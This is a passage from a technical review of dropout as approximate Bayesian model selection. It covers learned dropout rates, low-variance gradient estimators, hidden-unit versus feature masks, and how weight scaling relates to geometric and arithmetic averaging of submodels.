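Statisticians have met the same problem in practice. According to *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026), Carbonetto and Stephens reported in 2012 that inclusion probabilities from independent switches were inaccurate for correlated variables, and attributed this to the independence assumption. The 2026 paper keeps the independent switches but weights random draws by how well they match the posterior. *Approximating posteriors with high-dimensional nuisance parameters via integrated rotated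 Gaussian approximation* (2019) compared three fast approximations of the inclusion probabilities in simulations with correlated variables. Variational Bayes, the family that includes Maeda's algorithm, was the fastest but had the largest error.

Exact inclusion probabilities also need care, because a probability of 0.5 for each copy of a variable looks like no evidence. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) discusses priors that treat a group of copies as roughly one variable by lowering the prior probability of each copy. These priors correct the group's total weight but make each copy look even less probable.

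Correlation between inputs can be harmless if they aren't duplicates. Kappen and Gómez tested the Variational Garrote on three inputs, where the third was a noisy mixture of the other two and irrelevant to the output. Lasso is known to select the wrong inputs in this case. With 1,000 examples, the Variational Garrote gave the third input a weight of zero in all 100 trials.

### Gradients with less noise

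Later methods for neural networks mostly replaced Maeda's estimator. Gal and colleagues tried the score-function estimator for *Concrete Dropout* and found its variance unmanageable. They turned to a trick from *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which replaces the on-off switch with a number between 0 and 1:

z̃ = sigmoid( ( log(λ/(1−λ)) + log(u/(1−u)) ) / t )

Here u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant called the temperature. For a fixed u, z̃ changes smoothly with λ, so the program can differentiate the loss with respect to λ as it does for the weights. As t approaches 0, z̃ becomes an ordinary on-off switch. At the value Gal and colleagues used, t = 0.1, about 11% of the draws at λ = 0.5 fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Real dropout never produces these intermediate values, so the gradient is slightly wrong for the on-off version.

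Chang and colleagues apply the same relaxation to ranking input features, the task Maeda started from. They freeze the weights of a trained network, learn one keep probability for each input, and rank the features by these probabilities. Their objective replaces the divergence from a prior with a fixed penalty for each feature kept, and they set the size of the penalty by cross-validation.

That removes the entropy term. For binary switches, the objective is then linear in each keep probability when the others are fixed, so at least one optimal solution sets every keep probability to 0 or 1. The intermediate values used for the ranking presumably come from the relaxation or from stopping training before it converged. In the example with two copies, a moderate penalty again favours keeping one copy and dropping the other.

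On simulated data with 40 features, half of them informative, the learned ranking had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the true one. Ranking features by how much performance dropped when each was shuffled gave 0.931. When the features mattered only in pairs, the learned ranking scored 0.909, shuffling 0.900 and lasso −0.073. Chang and colleagues argue that their method also ranks correlated features better than lasso does, but these simulations don't test that because their features were independent.

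*Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Boluki, Ardywibowo and colleagues, 2020) kept real on-off switches and reduced the noise differently. Its estimator, ARM, draws one uniform number u for each switch and builds two opposed masks from it. In the first mask, a switch is on if u > 1 − λ, and in the second, if u < λ. ARM runs the network with both masks, subtracts the second loss from the first, and multiplies the difference by u − 0.5. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient with respect to the log-odds of λ. Any constant in the loss cancels in the subtraction, which removes the noise that dominated the one-feature example.

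In a small network where they could calculate the true gradient, ARM had no bias and a smaller overall error than the Concrete relaxation. They also compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with a 19-layer image classifier:

| Dropout rates | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 91.61 |
| One learned rate for all dropout layers (ARM) | 92.11 |
| Learned with the Concrete relaxation | 92.72 |
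| Learned with ARM | 93.47 |

Even a single shared learned rate beat the fixed rate here, unlike in Maeda's experiment. But the comparison with Concrete Dropout does not isolate the effect of the gradient estimator, because Boluki and colleagues allow each unit its own rate, while Concrete Dropout usually has one per layer.

ARM needs a lot of computation when the rates depend on earlier layers. Fan and colleagues let the rates vary with the input and needed extra passes in proportion to the number of dropout layers, so they used a simpler version for a network with up to 62 of these layers.

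Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, multiplied units by normally distributed noise instead of on/off switches, which made differentiation easy. But training got stuck when the noise became large, so they capped it at the equivalent of a dropout rate of 0.5. This cap rules out feature selection because even a useless unit cannot be removed.

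### What happens to the rates as data grow

The reply to Osband was that learned keep probabilities go to 1 as data accumulate. With a shared mask and a separate rate for each feature, this happens for every feature that improves the fit, even slightly.

The experiments by Gal and colleagues partly confirm the reply. On MNIST, with three hidden layers of 512 units, the learned dropout rates fell to zero in the first two layers as the training set grew, but changed little in the later ones. The learned rates were higher in larger networks, except in the first layer.

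Concrete Dropout learns a single rate for the whole input layer, and on a set of standard regression problems that rate always fell to essentially zero. This looks like what happened with Maeda's common rate. A layer-wide rate can't drop the useless features without also dropping the useful ones.

Gal and colleagues also concluded that dropout doesn't need a fixed rate to work, because their learned rates matched hand-tuned dropout on MNIST, at 98.6% accuracy. But in the linear example with co-adapted features, the protection came entirely from q staying at the prior. The two findings are compatible if the learned rates stay well above zero where the network needs regularisation, as they did in the later layers on MNIST. With much more data the rates should fall there too, but overfitting would then matter less.

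In Chang and colleagues' method, by contrast, the penalty per feature does not shrink as examples accumulate, so more data does not push every useful feature toward a keep probability of 1. A feature stays in only if it lowers the average loss by more than the penalty. This is probably the better rule for choosing which medical tests to run, one of the uses they have in mind.

Boluki and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset. Learned rates also may not settle within a single training run. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) used Concrete Dropout in a network that predicts the results of car-crash simulations. The network's 18 dropout rates all started at 0.05. Some approached 0.5 early in training, and the rates were still changing after the network had reached its best performance on validation data. Such rates depend on when training stops, so it would be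 a mistake to read them as posterior probabilities.

Other recent work learns or sets the rates without aiming at a posterior. *GRAFT* (2026), a method for predicting the time until an event such as death, selects features with gates that add normal noise to a learned number and clip the result to between 0 and 1. All the examples in a batch share one mask, so that the gates learn which features matter for the whole population rather than for single patients. Maeda has the same aim, but sharing a mask within a batch does not change the average gradient when the loss is a sum over examples. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) calculates, without using the bound, how the keep probability should change during training to minimise the error on new data for a small model with noisy labels. In one such case, the best constant value was about 0.68. Because the method optimises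 only prediction, the keep probability need not approach 1 or match the posterior probability of any submodel.

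## Is dropping a hidden unit the same kind of model choice as dropping an input feature?

The dropout bound treats feature switches and hidden-unit switches alike, so Maeda describes dropout as a way to choose both which input features to use and how many hidden units to have. But a posterior probability cannot mean quite the same thing in both cases, because a feature belongs to the data and a hidden unit belongs to one trained network.

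Including or dropping an input feature corresponds to a question about how the outcomes arise, such as whether blood pressure helps to predict an outcome once we know the other measurements. The answer doesn't depend on which network we train. Whether the 37th hidden unit matters can only be answered for a particular trained network, because the unit would have a different role after another training run.

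### Same function, different probabilities

Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their offsets and all their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of m units therefore has m! equivalent orderings. Training starts from random weights that follow the same distribution for every unit, so across many runs each unit is equally likely to end up in any role, while an input such as pixel 300 is the same pixel in every run. Averaging the inclusion probabilities over those runs would therefore give every hidden unit in the layer the same value.

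Matching the units of different networks by what they compute does not solve this problem either, because networks can divide the same function among their units in different ways. The four observations with y = x₁, noise variance 1 and a keep probability of 0.5 show how, if we assume for simplicity that every hidden unit outputs x₁ itself. The networks below differ only in their outgoing weights, and with all units on, each predicts x₁ exactly.

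| Outgoing weights | Inclusion probability of the units | Inclusion probability of x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.88 and 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.68 and 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 2 and −1 | 0.89 and 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 on each of ten units | 0.55 each | 0.88 |
| 0.01 on each of a hundred units | 0.505 each | 0.88 |

The last column is the posterior for the feature switch with all hidden units on. It never changes because, if f(x) is the full model's output, switching off features gives f(Z₁x), which is the same function with some inputs set to zero. So f determines every submodel that a feature mask can produce, however the network computes f. But f alone doesn't determine the output after a hidden unit is dropped, because that also depends on how the network computes f.

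Feature inclusion probabilities also depend on arbitrary choices. They depend on the fitted weights and on how the features are coded, because dropping a feature sets it to zero rather than marking it as missing. If x₁ had been recorded as 2 and 0 instead of 1 and −1, and the network had an offset of −1 to compensate, the full model would make the same predictions, but the inclusion probability would be 0.98. Refitting the offset for each mask would remove this effect. So a feature's inclusion probability can be a poor estimate, but it estimates something that exists outside the network.

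### How many different submodels are there?

The 2^(n+m) masks give fewer than 2^(n+m) functions, because when every hidden unit is off, the output is the constant σ(b₂) whatever the feature switches are. With three features and two hidden units, this happens for 8 of the 32 masks. The other 24 generally differ, which leaves 25 functions. Adding another hidden layer of two units gives 128 masks but only 76 functions, because an empty layer makes every switch below it irrelevant. Turning every feature off does not make the hidden switches irrelevant, because the hidden units still output constants, and different hidden masks add up different constants.

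Masks that give the same function do no harm to predictions, since the average adds their probabilities. But because of them, giving every mask the same prior probability doesn't give every function the same one. In the small network with 32 masks, the constant σ(b₂) has a prior probability of 1/4, rather than the 1/25 it would have if all distinct functions were equally likely. In a layer of 800 units this hardly matters, because the chance of switching off all of them is 1 in 2^800.

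Because hidden units can be relabelled, one might ignore which units are on and ask only how many the network needs. This is Maeda's second selection problem, and Polson and Sokolov likewise write that dropout regularises the number of hidden units, if one tries several probabilities and sees which works best. But dropping units independently gives a very narrow prior over that number. With 800 units and a keep probability of 0.5, the number of active units averages 400 and falls between 372 and 428 about 95% of the time. The probability of 300 or fewer is about one in a trillion. Standard dropout never updates this prior, so it does not usefully compare small networks with large ones. Trying several keep probabilities does compare them, but that is ordinary tuning and involves no posterior over masks.

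### An infinitely wide layer

The contrast is sharpest in a network with infinitely many hidden units, where part of the calculation is exact. Duvenaud, Rippel and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding pathologies in very deep networks*, examined dropout there for units and for inputs. Write the output as

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j w_j h_j(x)

where h_j(x) is the output of hidden unit j, and the weights w_j are random and independent with mean zero and variance σ². As m grows, f becomes a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′).

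Now suppose a switch z_j keeps each unit with probability p. The weight z_j w_j still has mean zero, and its variance is pσ². The central limit theorem depends only on this mean and variance, so the result is the same Gaussian process with kernel p·k, and multiplying the outputs by 1/√p restores the original. Duvenaud and colleagues conclude that dropping units from an infinitely wide layer does not change the model, because no single unit contributes more than an infinitesimal amount. (Their text gives the variance as p²σ² and rescales by 1/p. With the correct variance, that factor leaves the output variance twice as large as before at p = 0.5, so the conclusion holds only up to an overall scale.) Practically every individual mask also leads to the kernel p·k, so the submodels are all the same model and the data cannot be used to choose between them.

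Dropping an input feature has a different effect from dropping a hidden unit. Suppose the kernel is a product with one factor k_d for each of D features. Dropping feature d removes its factor, so the function no longer varies along that feature. With a keep probability of 0.5, exact averaging gives a mixture of 2^D Gaussian processes, each depending on a different subset of the features. For common kernels, this amounts to a spike-and-slab prior on the lengthscales, the distances over which the function varies. Each lengthscale is infinite with probability one half, which removes the feature.

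Data can distinguish these submodels. Suppose two inputs differ only in x₂, by enough that the function's values at the two inputs are practically independent when x₂ is on. Suppose also that the function has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.1. If the measured outputs are 1 and −1, the odds are about 3,700 to 1 in favour of keeping x₂. If both are 1, the odds are 3.7 to 1 against keeping it. Evidence can count against a feature here because a Gaussian process averages over functions instead of fitting one. This was not possible in the earlier regressions, which used fitted weights.

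With many features, the mixture has too many components to compute. Duvenaud and colleagues point to a single Gaussian process with the same covariance, the product of the factors (1 + k_d)/2. It describes a sum of 2^D functions, one for each subset of the features, and allows exact inference in time that grows with D² instead of 2^D. The drawback for model selection is that a single Gaussian process has no separate submodels to weight.

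These calculations use one mask for all inputs. If each input gets a fresh mask, dropout with 1/p scaling raises the variance at each input but doesn't change the covariance between different inputs. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves this for dropout on the last hidden layer of a very wide network, where only the diagonal terms of the kernels change. Fresh unit masks therefore act like independent noise on each output, so again there are no models to select between.

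The analysis above averages over the weights, whereas Maeda holds them fixed. With fixed weights, masks can still change the output of an infinitely wide network, because in the formula for f, the variance of the output over random masks is p(1−p) times the average of (w_j h_j)², which does not shrink with m. *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) proves that for random weights this variation becomes normally distributed in every layer, although trained wide networks in the same study behaved differently. But one switch changes the output by only w_j h_j/√m, so for a fixed dataset, each unit's inclusion probability returns to p as the layer widens, even if the switches together still affect the output.

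### What unit masks do in large trained networks

Whether dropped hidden units matter jointly depends on the scaling. If the output is the average of m units, with their sum divided by m instead of √m, its variance over masks shrinks as 1/m. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) studies dropout training in such networks with squared error. It splits dropout's effect on a weight update into three parts: noise in the network's output, a random choice of which units get updated, and a penalty. The penalty is the variance term behind the ridge identity, and it arises because training uses the same mask to compute the output and the gradient.

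With a fixed keep probability and a fixed learning rate, the only effect of dropout that remains as the width grows is the random choice of units. The penalty remains only if the learning rate and the keep probability are both of order 1/width or smaller, so that only a few units are on at each step however wide the layer is. Chizat and colleagues call such learning rates impractical and suggest that anyone who wants the penalty add it directly to the loss.

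In July 2026, Javier Maass and Lénaïc Chizat proved a similar result for deep residual networks, where each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers. *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets* compares dropout with random gradient masking, which runs the full network and applies the mask only to the weight update. If the network has L layers of M units and each unit's contribution is scaled by 1/(LM), the signal passes through LM independent switches whose effects average out. At a fixed keep probability, the two training methods differ by at most order 1/L + 1/√(LM), so the difference vanishes as the depth grows, even if the width stays fixed.

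The proof covers a fixed training horizon and assumes smoother layers than standard ones. In experiments on distinguishing handwritten 4s from 7s, with L and M between 8 and 1,024, the difference shrank at the predicted rate. The two methods had roughly the same test losses, which differed from those of ordinary training.

Random gradient masking never evaluates a submodel, and its average update is the ordinary gradient of the full model. So where dropout is equivalent to random gradient masking, dropout's benefit cannot come from averaging different submodels. It cannot come from preventing co-adaptation either, since every masked update depends on all the units. In that case, the dropout bound for a fixed dataset equals the log marginal likelihood, but only because practically all the submodels make the same predictions.

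It is still unclear why the masking helps. Chizat and colleagues offer the partial explanation that it lets a few units take larger steps than ordinary training could take without becoming unstable. In their small test, which used a network of width 4,000 on two MNIST classes, masking only the gradient did almost as well as dropout, while masking only the forward pass gave no improvement.

The equivalence fails if the factor is 1/√(LM) instead of 1/(LM), because the masks then still change the output in the limit. It also fails if dropout acts on the first and last layers, which convert the input to the running list and the list to the output. Adding layers or units per layer does not dilute those masks, just as it would not dilute masks on input features. But an entry of the running list, like a hidden unit, does not correspond to the same thing across training runs, so a mask can have a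 lasting effect on predictions without being a hypothesis about the data.

Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, looked for dropout's implicit penalty in networks of ordinary size. At the minimum of a loss plus a ridge penalty λ‖θ‖², the gradients of the two terms cancel. So for each network trained with dropout, they computed the gradient of the training loss with dropout off and found the λ whose penalty gradient came closest to cancelling it. They did this for 480 MNIST classifiers with three or five hidden layers of 128, 256 or 512 units, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.5.

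In the narrower networks, the estimated λ rose sharply at high dropout rates. In the wider ones, it was generally smaller and stayed flat or fell as the dropout rate increased. This is only weak evidence that the penalty shrinks with width, because ridge explained only a small part of the gradient and even the networks trained without dropout had positive estimates. Retraining networks with three layers of 256 units gave a clearer result, with a median test accuracy of 98.35% with dropout at a rate of 0.3, 97.86% without dropout, and 97.85% with the fitted ridge penalty in place of dropout. Dropout's penalty depends on the data even in linear regression, and a single λ for all weights ignores this, so a penalty of another form might do better.

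Maeda's model-selection reading therefore applies to hidden units only in a narrow sense. A posterior over unit masks could help decide which units to remove from a single trained network, provided the network is small enough, or the data plentiful enough, for individual units to noticeably affect the likelihood. In the table, using ten copies of the data raises the inclusion probability in the hundred-unit network from 0.505 to 0.55. Learning how many hidden units a problem needs would require training networks of different sizes and comparing them.

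## Why can one network with scaled weights stand in for the average?

Weight scaling replaces the average over all the submodels with a single pass through the full model. In a classifier without hidden layers, the result is a geometric average of the submodels' predictions. In deeper networks it approximates that average, and the evidence that the approximation is good comes mostly from experiments.

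### The exact case

Softmax regression is a classifier without hidden layers. Under mask z, it gives each class c a score

s_c(z) = b_c + Σ_i z_i θ_ic x_i

and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(c|x, z, θ) = exp(s_c(z)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(z))

The renormalised geometric mean of the submodels is calculated by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities over all masks, exponentiating, and rescaling so that the class probabilities add up to one. A four-step derivation shows that this equals the output of a single pass with scaled weights.

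1. The logarithm of a submodel's probability is s_c(z) − log N(z), where N(z) is the sum in the denominator. N(z) is the same for every class.
2. Averaging over masks gives E_z[s_c(z)] − E_z[log N(z)].
3. After exponentiating, the second term is a factor that all classes share, so rescaling removes it. What remains is the softmax of the average scores.
4. The score is linear in the switches, so its average is b_c + Σ_i p θ_ic x_i. This is the score of the full model with every weight multiplied by p.

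*Understanding Dropout* (Baldi and Sadowski, 2013) proves the two-class version for any probability distribution over submodels. The switches need not be independent, because only the average of each switch matters. The result therefore also holds when masks are weighted by their posterior, if each feature's weight is multiplied by its posterior inclusion probability instead of p. However, Bayesian model averaging uses the arithmetic mean of the submodels' probabilities, not the normalized geometric mean that weight scaling gives.

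In an earlier example, a sigmoid output receives an input of 4 when a single switch is on and 0 when it is off, with p = 0.5. The two submodels give class 1 probabilities of 0.98 and 0.50.

| | Probability of class 1 | Log-probability if class 1 is correct | Log-probability if class 0 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the submodels' log-probabilities | – | −0.356 | −2.356 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.741 | −0.300 | −1.351 |
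| Geometric mean, renormalised (equal to scaled weights) | 0.881 | −0.127 | −2.127 |

The first row is the dropout bound for this one example, and both means lie above it. The geometric mean beats it by 0.229 whichever class is correct. In general, for softmax regression,

E_z[log p(y|x, z, θ)] = log p_scaled(y|x, θ) + log Z(x, θ)

where p_scaled is the prediction with scaled weights and Z is the sum of the geometric means over all classes before rescaling. Z is at most 1, and equals 1 only if all the submodels agree. It does not depend on the correct answer. So for this model, dropout training is ordinary maximum-likelihood training of the scaled network plus a penalty, −log Z, for disagreement among the submodels. The same holds for linear regression, where the penalty is half the variance of the submodels' predictions (with noise variance 1). That is the ridge penalty from the earlier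 derivation.

### What hidden layers change

Step 4 can fail when a hidden unit applies a non-linear function, because the average of the unit's outputs may not equal its output at the average input. Take a rectified unit, which outputs max(0, input), with two features equal to 1, weights of 2 and −2, and p = 0.5. Over the four masks it outputs 0, 2, 0 and 0, which averages 0.5. With scaled weights, its input and output are both 0. With weights of 2 and 1, both methods give 1.5, because no mask pushes the input below zero.

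Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, pointed out that scaling is exact wherever each unit is linear over the range of inputs that the masks produce, even if the network as a whole is not linear. They argued that dropout training pushes networks towards this condition, since each unit learns to give roughly the same output whichever of its inputs are missing. On MNIST, the geometric mean of the sampled submodels' predicted distributions came closer to the scaled network's distribution as they sampled more submodels. The match was better for maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, than for tanh units, which curve everywhere.

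For sigmoid units, Baldi and Sadowski located the error exactly. A unit's average input is the sum of the average outputs below it, each multiplied by its weight and keep probability, and the sigmoid of that average input is the renormalised geometric mean of the unit's outputs. Both statements are exact. The approximation is to pass this geometric mean up to the next layer as if it were the arithmetic mean. If a unit's output has average E and variance V over the masks, they estimate the error as

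E − (geometric mean) ≈ V(1 − 2E)/(1 − 2V)

This estimate is poor when the submodels disagree. For the unit in the table it gives −0.03, but the true difference is −0.14. If the switch changes the input by 1 instead of 4, the estimate is still only about half the true difference, because the derivation drops terms as large as the ones it keeps. Baldi and Sadowski also derive an upper bound on the error that never exceeds 0.19, and conclude that the error is always small. But the error in the example is 0.24 when the switch changes the input by 10.

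Their simulation is more reassuring than the formula. They ran 10,000 random masks on a fixed input in an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,200 units. The difference between a unit's average over the masks and its value in the scaled network grew very slowly from layer to layer, and only for active units. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) gives a general reason, using a relative of dropout that randomly resets weights to their pretrained values. Deviations from the average weights cancel to first order, so the average weights give roughly the average output. The second-order term remains and grows with the variance that the masks cause.

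Transformers, the architecture of current language models, add another mismatch, which Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, analysed. Transformers normalise a layer's input by dividing it by its root mean square, and the usual place for dropout is just before this step. Scaling up the surviving units preserves their average but raises their mean square, so in training the division shrinks the signal too much. The average that reaches the next layer is smaller than at prediction by the factor

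(1 + κ(1 − p)/p)^(−1/2)

where κ is the mean square of the part under dropout, relative to that of the whole input. For p = 0.9 and κ = 0.5 this is 0.97. Vasylenko and colleagues found that moving dropout to after the normalisation makes the averages match but still inflates the variance in training, so they also derived a version that corrects the variance. With dropout in the new position, transformers coped much better with texts longer than those they had trained on.

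### Running every submodel

Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, avoided sampling by using networks small enough to run under every mask. The networks had two hidden layers of ten rectified units, with dropout in the hidden layers only, which gives 2^20 masks, or about a million. They trained 50 networks with different settings on each of seven two-class problems: four pairs of MNIST digits, two pairs of forest types and an artificial problem with two inputs.

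Test error did not differ significantly between weight scaling and the exact geometric mean on any of the seven problems. The geometric and arithmetic means also had similar error rates. The relative difference rarely exceeded 20%, except on the artificial problem, and the absolute difference never exceeded 0.75 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the three methods choose the same class, but weaker evidence that they give the same probabilities. In the table above, the two means are 0.88 and 0.74, but both choose class 1. The networks were also tiny. In 2026, Hanada still describes weight scaling as a good approximation on empirical grounds, without a proof for deep networks.

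### Is it the averaging that helps?

In the same paper, Warde-Farley and colleagues tried to separate the effect of averaging from dropout's other effects. They trained 360 networks on MNIST, each with its own weights, its own resampled training set and one mask fixed throughout training. The geometric mean of their predictions had a test error of 1.66%, against 1.06% for one network trained with dropout. Sharing weights therefore seems to do more than reduce the computation needed for averaging. The comparison somewhat favours dropout, because they had tuned the training settings for the dropout network and because 360 networks cover very few of the possible masks.

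Their other test kept the random masks but changed the objective. Ordinary dropout updates one random submodel at a time to raise the probability that this submodel gives to the correct answer. "Dropout boosting" also updates one random submodel at a time, but it tries to raise the probability given by the whole ensemble, which they approximated by weight scaling. If dropout works by making the network robust to noise, boosting should work too, since both use the same noise. Across 50 matched sets of training settings, dropout consistently beat training without dropout, while boosting did not differ significantly from training without dropout (p > 0.7).

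For a network without hidden layers, the equation above explains this result. Boosting maximises log p_scaled and leaves out log Z, so it amounts to maximum-likelihood training of the scaled network. In the regression with four observations, the scaled network is exactly right at the weights (2, 0), so boosting leaves them unchanged, whereas dropout moves them to (1, 0). Both procedures predict with scaled weights, so averaging at prediction time cannot explain dropout's advantage in this experiment, which must come from training each submodel to predict well alone.

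### One bound, many models

Dropout training also leaves open which average to use for prediction. Melis and colleagues define a model for every order α between 0 and 1 by taking the power mean of the submodels' probabilities,

M_α = ( E_z[p(y|x, z, θ)^α] )^(1/α)

and dividing by Z_α, the sum of M_α over all classes. At α = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Two inequalities show that the dropout bound lies below the log-likelihood of every one of these models:

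log M_α − log Z_α ≥ log M_α ≥ E_z[log p(y|x, z, θ)]

The left inequality holds because Z_α is at most 1 when α is at most 1. The right one is Jensen's inequality. For the arithmetic mean, Z is 1, so the whole gap comes from Jensen's inequality. For the geometric mean, the right inequality holds with equality, so the whole gap comes from Z.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* that the same guarantee holds for any collection of predictors. For every order from 0 to 1, the combined prediction has a log-likelihood at least as high as the members' average. They also showed that for every order outside that range, the guarantee fails for some pair of predictors.

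Melis and colleagues then extend the family by lowering the dropout rate at evaluation only. With less dropout the submodels disagree less, so both gaps tend to shrink. With no dropout, the only model left is the deterministic scaled network, whose bound equals its log-likelihood. They conclude that this model matches the true objective most closely.

That conclusion requires the average prediction to stay the same as the dropout rate falls, which may not happen with hidden units. Melis and colleagues acknowledge this bias and offer no solution. Suppose the correct output for the rectified unit with weights 2 and −2 is 2. The average squared error over the four masks is 3, while the scaled network outputs 0 and has an error of 4. With noise variance 1 and the constant omitted, the dropout bound is −1.5 and the deterministic model's log-likelihood is −2, so the dropout bound is not a lower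 bound for the deterministic model.

The bias seems to matter little in their trained networks, since the fit to the training text kept improving as they lowered the dropout rate to zero. The ranking on held-out data depends on the task. The figures are average negative log-probabilities, so lower is better. Enwik8 is Wikipedia text predicted character by character, and the last two rows are for word-by-word language models.

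| Held-out data | Scaled weights | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Arithmetic mean at 80% of the dropout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Enwik8 | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Penn Treebank | 4.110 | 4.093 | 4.080 | 4.061 |
| Wikitext-2 | 4.236 | 4.235 | 4.228 | 4.203 |

### Why language models prefer the arithmetic mean

Melis and colleagues attribute the advantage of the arithmetic mean in language modelling to smoothing. An arithmetic mean stays well above zero if even a few submodels give an outcome a moderate probability, while a geometric mean drops sharply if a few submodels give it a probability near zero. In the example with one switch, class 0 gets 0.26 from the arithmetic mean and 0.12 from the geometric mean.

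This extra caution helps with rare words. On held-out Penn Treebank text, the scaled network did better than the arithmetic mean for words that occur more than 25,000 times, at 1.58 against 1.68, but worse for words that occur fewer than 20 times, at 9.20 against 8.97. On the training text it did better for both common and rare words, so its problem with rare words is overconfidence on new text. On MNIST, where the classes are about equally common in training and testing, the scaled network has no such problem, and smoothing only makes the probabilities less accurate.

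Dividing the scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax can smooth the probabilities without any averaging. A temperature above 1 makes them flatter. Melis and colleagues tuned the temperature on validation data and measured perplexity on test data, where lower perplexity is better.

| Test perplexity | Penn Treebank | Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled weights | 58.6 | 65.9 |
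| Scaled weights, tuned temperature | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Arithmetic mean at 80% of the dropout rate | 55.3 | 63.7 |

Tuning the temperature recovers 2.6 of the 3.3 points between the first and last rows on the Penn Treebank, and 1.4 of 2.2 on Wikitext-2. Tuning it did not improve the best arithmetic mean, as expected if that mean was already smooth enough.

The Gaussian approximation of Wang and Manning, from the section on Maeda's derivation, suggests a possible explanation for the remaining points. It divides the mean input to a sigmoid by a factor that is also a temperature, and this factor is higher for inputs on which the submodels disagree more. In the one-switch example the factor is 1.6, while the temperature that reproduces the arithmetic mean exactly is 1.9. A single tuned temperature applies the same correction to every word, including those on which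 the submodels agree.

Recent comparisons using separately trained networks also find that no single way of averaging is always best. When Razafindralambo and colleagues combined ten networks at a time, the best order of power mean was between 0.3 and 0.5 for images of skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews, and about 1.4 for CIFAR-100, slightly outside the guaranteed range. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), averaging the scores, which amounts to a geometric mean, was more accurate than averaging the probabilities for every ensemble size from two to eight on one dataset. The difference was smaller when the networks were first calibrated so that their confidence matched their accuracy.

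The answer probably depends on how confident the members are. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives a case where the geometric mean is exactly right. Two sources have separate evidence, and each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies. Averaging the log-odds halves each report and adds the results, which gives the correct total.

Dropout submodels need not be overconfident in this way. In Maeda's simulated classification problem, each informative feature gives independent evidence, and its ideal weight is 0.2 whichever other features are on. With unlimited data, dropout would therefore learn 0.2, and every submodel would give the log-odds that its own features justify. Scaling the weights by p = 0.5 then halves the correct log-odds. The predicted class stays the same, but the scaled network is underconfident, and an arithmetic mean would be even more so.

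### Does dropout train a deterministic network?

Melis and colleagues concluded that dropout mainly trains a deterministic network. For softmax regression this is exactly true, because dropout decomposes into a scaled network and a penalty. The failure of dropout boosting also fits this conclusion, since it kept the averaging but removed the penalty, and the benefit disappeared.

If the penalty is what matters, training should work without random masks. *Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) replaced the masks in transformers with data-dependent penalties on the weights. On CIFAR-10, a seven-layer transformer reached 85.1% accuracy with ordinary dropout in its feed-forward layers and 86.1% with the paper's penalty there instead. A penalty from earlier theory, which multiplies each hidden unit's squared outgoing weights by its average squared activation, reached 86.0%.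 It is the ridge penalty with hidden units in place of features. The differences are within about two standard deviations, so the results suggest only that the penalties match dropout.

The result is encouraging, since a single ridge penalty failed in the experiments by Rudoler and colleagues. However, it does not come from simply replacing dropout with its own penalty, because the penalty that Agrawal and colleagues derive treats each layer separately and contains terms that the variance over masks does not. The penalty's effect also depends on where it is applied. Applying it to the attention queries or keys, which determine how much each part of the input draws on the others, lowered accuracy to about 84%.

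In a larger test of dropout at prediction time, Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 transformers on yes-or-no questions and ran each with 100 random masks. They computed the accuracy of each pass separately and then averaged the 100 accuracies, so the experiment compares the scaled network with a typical single submodel. In 10 of the 19, accuracy was higher with dropout off. Turning dropout on lowered one model's accuracy from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is chance level. These results don't show that the scaled network beats the average of the submodels' predictions, which could have been much more accurate than a single submodel.

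The deterministic view describes training better than it describes prediction. Even in softmax regression, the submodels shape the weights, because the penalty measures their disagreement. On both word-level language models, the best average over masks beat the scaled network after temperature tuning, by 0.7 or 0.8 points of perplexity. That gain is small for the computation needed to run the network many times.

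## What changes when the network's weights are also treated as uncertain?

Maeda's model treats only the mask as uncertain, so the marginal likelihood penalises the full model for its switches (by at most log 2 each at a keep probability of 0.5) but not for its fitted weights. A network with 784 pixels, 800 hidden units and ten output classes has 1,584 switches and about 635,000 weights. If those weights memorised the labels of 60,000 images, even random labels, the log marginal likelihood would be at least −1,098, while guessing among the ten classes gives about −138,000. Averaging over masks therefore does little to stop the weights from overfitting.

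The Bayesian solution is to give the weights a prior too and average over them. Several interpretations of dropout are attempts to do this, and they differ mainly in where the random on/off variables are placed.

### What a weight costs

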